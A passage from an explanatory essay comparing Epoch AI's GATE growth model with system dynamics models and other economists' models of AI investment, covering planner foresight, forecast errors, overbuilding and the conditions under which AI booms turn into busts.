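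Ordinary capital has a milder adjustment cost, which the paper misstates in one place. It says that if the economy invests as much in a year as its existing stock of ordinary capital is worth, about 70 percent of the money is lost. Under the paper's equation, about 27 percent is lost and 73 percent becomes new capital.

### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI reported at the model's launch that, during automation, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in the default run, AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, and the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. They call that growth figure extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

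Three optional modules make the model's growth projections less aggressive. The first prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. The second makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, to represent research spillovers (the benefits of a company's research that go to others). The third makes the planner uncertain about how much AI will ever be able to do. With all three switched on, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

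Underestimating the returns to research by a factor of ten hardly changes investment in the first year. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks reduces first-year investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That is still more than 40 times the $381 billion that the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data spent in 2025.

Potlogea and Ho defend the large investment by arguing that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward could be worth enormous sums. They suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of future taxes and regulation, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and reluctance to believe in drastic change. They conclude that the world may be investing too little, but acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation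 deserves at least as much weight, because investment is the only major GATE result that could be checked immediately, and it was wrong by a factor of more than 60.

In its documentation, Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts, and recommends using the model for broad patterns instead of exact numbers. Some of the limitations it lists make automation look too easy. GATE leaves out shortages of training data, limits on electricity supply and rules that reserve some jobs for people. It also assumes that software can replace any worker, although many jobs would require robots.

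Other omissions in GATE make growth look too slow. For example, AI does not speed up scientific progress outside computing. Nor does it directly speed up AI research, because software progress depends on how much the planner spends, not on how capable the AI systems are. GATE therefore cannot be used to test the acceleration condition as Cunningham and colleagues wrote it. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot produce the usual picture of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself rapidly while the rest of the economy changes little. This gap looks more serious now that METR has published evidence, in 2026, that AI is speeding up AI research.

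Epoch AI does not appear to have released a later version. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member describes a model that matches the original. It has more than forty parameters, a "clunky" method of finding the best plan, and modules that can make the simulation unstable. The documentation advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists, because the software may have failed to find the best plan.

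### The real differences

Both kinds of model have stocks, flows and loops. They differ in what happens between one year's stocks and the next year's investment.

| Issue | System dynamics models of AI | GATE | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How investment is decided | Companies and investors follow rules based on what they can observe | A planner chooses the best path for the whole economy | A rule can produce waste; GATE shows what an ideal plan would achieve |
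| Whether plans can prove wrong | Yes, in either direction | No; with the optional modules, the planner can be too pessimistic | GATE cannot show a boom that ends in disappointment |
| Whether markets clear | Orders can pile up and machines can stand idle | There are no market prices, and the planner puts all useful resources to work | GATE cannot show a glut or a queue |
| How delays enter | Orders take time to arrive | Fast expansion costs more | In GATE, nothing already on order arrives after conditions change |
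| Politics and finance | Loops can make lenders withdraw or voters demand limits | Users can add taxes or caps; nobody borrows | GATE cannot show a credit crisis or a backlash caused by AI itself |

A steep adjustment cost and a long construction time both slow growth, but they behave differently when growth stops. If the planner in GATE no longer wants hardware, purchases fall to zero at once. If data centres take two years to build, orders from the previous two years may still arrive. Epoch AI justifies GATE's steep adjustment costs partly by citing evidence that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start producing, so GATE represents a delay as a cost.

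GATE has the advantage of limiting total spending, since consumption and investment together cannot exceed output. Many system dynamics models of a single industry have no such limit. In the invented industry, investors could fund 50 percent growth every year, with no check on where they got the money. At that rate, an industry that began by spending $1 trillion a year would be spending more than the world's present output after twelve years.

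### When the expected demand fails to appear

Suppose the invented industry has 100 units of compute, all in use, after demand grew by 50 percent last year. Construction takes two years, and companies have ordered only replacements. Demand now stops growing. If companies expect last year's growth to continue, they build enough to meet demand for 225 units, since 100 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 225.

| How investors decide (illustrative) | Capacity after two years | Idle capacity |
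|---|---|---|
| They assume that last year's growth will continue | 225 | 125 |
| They know that demand will stay at 100 | 100 | 0 |
| They give even odds to demand of 100 and 225, and a unit in use earns three times its cost | 225 | 125 |
| They give the same odds, and a unit in use earns one and a half times its cost | 100 | 0 |

The rule based on recent growth makes the kind of forecast error described earlier, which leaves more than half the capacity idle. A fifth of the chips retire each year, so the excess takes more than three and a half years to disappear, and chipmakers receive no orders in the meantime.

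Investors with perfect foresight never overinvest because they overestimate demand. In GATE, a user could represent weak demand by raising the compute that automation requires, but the planner would know about the change from the first year and invest less from the start. The run would produce a smaller AI industry than the default run. Comparing the two would not show what happens when an economy invests for the larger industry and gets the smaller one.

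The table's last two rows show that optimizing investors can also overbuild if they do not know the future. An extra unit has a 50% chance of being useful. If a useful unit earns three times its cost, the extra unit earns 1.5 times its cost on average, so it is worth building. If it turns out not to be useful, the industry has the same idle capacity as under the simple rule.

GATE's uncertainty module comes close to this case but excludes the failure. The user gives the planner several possible limits on automation and the odds of each, such as even odds that AI will stop at 30 percent of tasks or go on to 100 percent. The two possibilities look identical until AI reaches 30 percent, so the odds stay even until then. When AI passes that point, the planner learns that full automation is possible and revises the plan.

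The planner never learns that full automation is unattainable, because Epoch AI fixed the true path so that AI always reaches it. The module can therefore show investors who were too cautious, but not too hopeful. The spillover module has the same bias. Its planner underestimates the benefits of research and keeps its original plan for the whole simulation, even as research keeps turning out better than expected.

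Epoch AI made this choice to study the transition to AI that can do every task, and optimization doesn't require it. A programmer could make the 30 percent limit the true one, and part of the hardware would then turn out to have no use. The consequences would still be mild: the planner would stop buying hardware, and about half of it would disappear within two years. No company would default, because the planner has no debts.

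### Economists' models with overinvestment and busts

GATE is only one example of an economic model. In other recent models, investors optimize but still invest too much, and some of these models end in a crash.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A textbook example shows why this leads to overspending. Companies compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two companies, each does best by spending 25, for a total of 50. With five, each spends 16 and the total rises to 80. This happens even though no company miscalculates, because each ignores how its own spending lowers its rivals' chances.

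In this example, the industry's surplus falls from 50 to 20 as the number of companies rises. If the prize then turns out to be worth only 50, the five companies lose a combined 30. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS economists similarly find that more intense competition raises investment and reduces the sector's surplus, which could become negative if AI proves disappointing.

The BIS working paper models companies that compete strategically. In a cautious baseline, they invest about 50 percent more than is socially efficient. Investment reaches about three times the efficient level if demand for AI responds less to lower prices, presumably because extra capacity then mostly takes revenue from rivals instead of serving new customers. The companies also borrow to invest and own stakes in one another. After a disappointment, they have to sell specialized hardware at low prices, which causes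 further losses, and one failure can spread to other companies. This is a reinforcing loop like those in system dynamics models.

Taken literally, the BIS baseline implies that AI companies should invest about a third less, while GATE's default run implies that the world should invest more than 60 times as much. Both models compare investment with what would be best for society, so the disagreement comes from their other assumptions rather than from whether people optimize. GATE assumes that AI will eventually do all work, and it has a single planner and therefore no competition. In the BIS model, companies compete and the payoff is much less certain.

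Wachter and Wachter's model, whose calibration to company spending appeared earlier, also lets careful investors overbuild. It divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In any year, productivity in the AI sector may jump by a factor of 2.7. Companies must choose next year's capital before they know whether a jump will come. In the simplest version, without adjustment costs, the chance of a jump multiplies the capital they want by

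(1 − p + p × 2.7^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where p is the probability of a jump and α is capital's share of income. If p is 0.5, the value Wachter and Wachter use for a two-year period, and α is a third (an illustrative value), the result is about 1.78. Companies build 78 percent more than present productivity alone would justify. If no jump comes, they have too much. If it comes, they have about a third less than they would have built had they known.

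If the chances in two such years are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that neither brings another jump. Wachter and Wachter's abstract gives an extra 5 to 58 percentage points of cumulative economic growth by 2030 across their scenarios, although their introduction puts the most extreme case at about 40. They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with spending. But they assume that wages and financing adjust without friction, so the model is better at showing how a bad bet arises than how a financial crisis would unfold afterwards.

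Overoptimism can have lasting benefits, which a modeller who counts every overvaluation as waste would miss. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a loop in which AI capital shifts income towards its owners, who save more. Their saving lowers interest rates, which supports more capital. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and it will not move from the low level to the high one if shares are correctly priced. Temporarily overvalued shares can move it there by encouraging a burst of investment. The extra capital can remain after share prices fall, leaving the economy richer.

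### What each side objects to

Economists' main objection to system dynamics is that its decision rules are arbitrary and do not change when circumstances do. In the invented industry, investors supply three units of money for each unit of new revenue. Nothing explains why the number is three, or why investors would still use it after losing money in two busts. Fixed rules also don't account for announcements. If a government promised to pay half the cost of all chips bought from next year, sensible companies would postpone their orders, but companies following a rule based on last year's growth would keep buying at full price.

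This objection is strongest for policies that people can anticipate and for long simulations, where they have time to learn. It is weaker when mistakes take years to appear, or when managers see only their own part of the system, as at General Electric's appliance plants. A modeller can answer part of the objection by basing rules on interviews and order records, and by letting people in the model revise a rule that keeps failing.

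System dynamicists object in turn that nobody has the foresight of GATE's planner. No company knows how much compute it will take to automate every job, let alone what the best investment will be 160 years from now. Economists can reply that perfect foresight provides a benchmark, as a frictionless surface does in physics. That is a fair defence of using GATE to estimate what AI investment could be worth, but not of using it to predict how much companies will invest next year.

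Optimizing models also require arbitrary choices. A GATE user who switches on the spillover module has to decide how much the planner undervalues research. Potlogea and Ho used a factor of ten. They also worry that adding more and more bottlenecks to get believable growth would amount to forcing the answer they wanted, which is much the same complaint economists make about decision rules.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by comparing cloud companies' past plans with the demand that followed. Investors who make the best use of their information will sometimes build too much and sometimes too little, but their errors should not follow a pattern they could have noticed. Companies that expect recent growth to continue will predictably build too much after fast growth and too little after slow growth. A single boom would not be enough evidence, because both kinds of investor can overbuild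 once.

### Which model suits which question

A growth simulator is the better choice for questions about the whole economy over decades, such as how much output would rise if AI did half of all work, whether the remaining human tasks would hold growth back, or how much a society would gain by automating sooner. The answers depend mainly on production and on how much the economy can afford to invest, and GATE models both in detail. Users should try several values for the compute that full automation requires, because nobody knows the true value and GATE's planner treats it as certain.

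System dynamics suits questions about timing and disruption, such as whether today's shortage of memory chips could lead to a glut in 2028, or how a two-year delay in regulation would affect AI capability. The modeller needs evidence about how people place orders, grant loans or pass laws, because without it the length and size of a simulated cycle mean little.

A contest model like the one from the BIS is more suitable than either for studying rivalry between a few large companies. It can show whether companies would overinvest even if they forecast demand correctly, in which case better forecasts would not solve the problem. Wachter and Wachter's method of working backwards from current spending is the most direct way to infer companies' expectations, provided that rivalry is not driving the spending.

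Modellers can also combine the approaches. Epoch AI designed GATE's equations for AI development so that others could use them in different models. A modeller could keep those equations, replace the planner with companies that follow investment rules, and add construction delays and debt. Running the same equations with a planner and comparing the results would then show how much the companies' mistakes cost.
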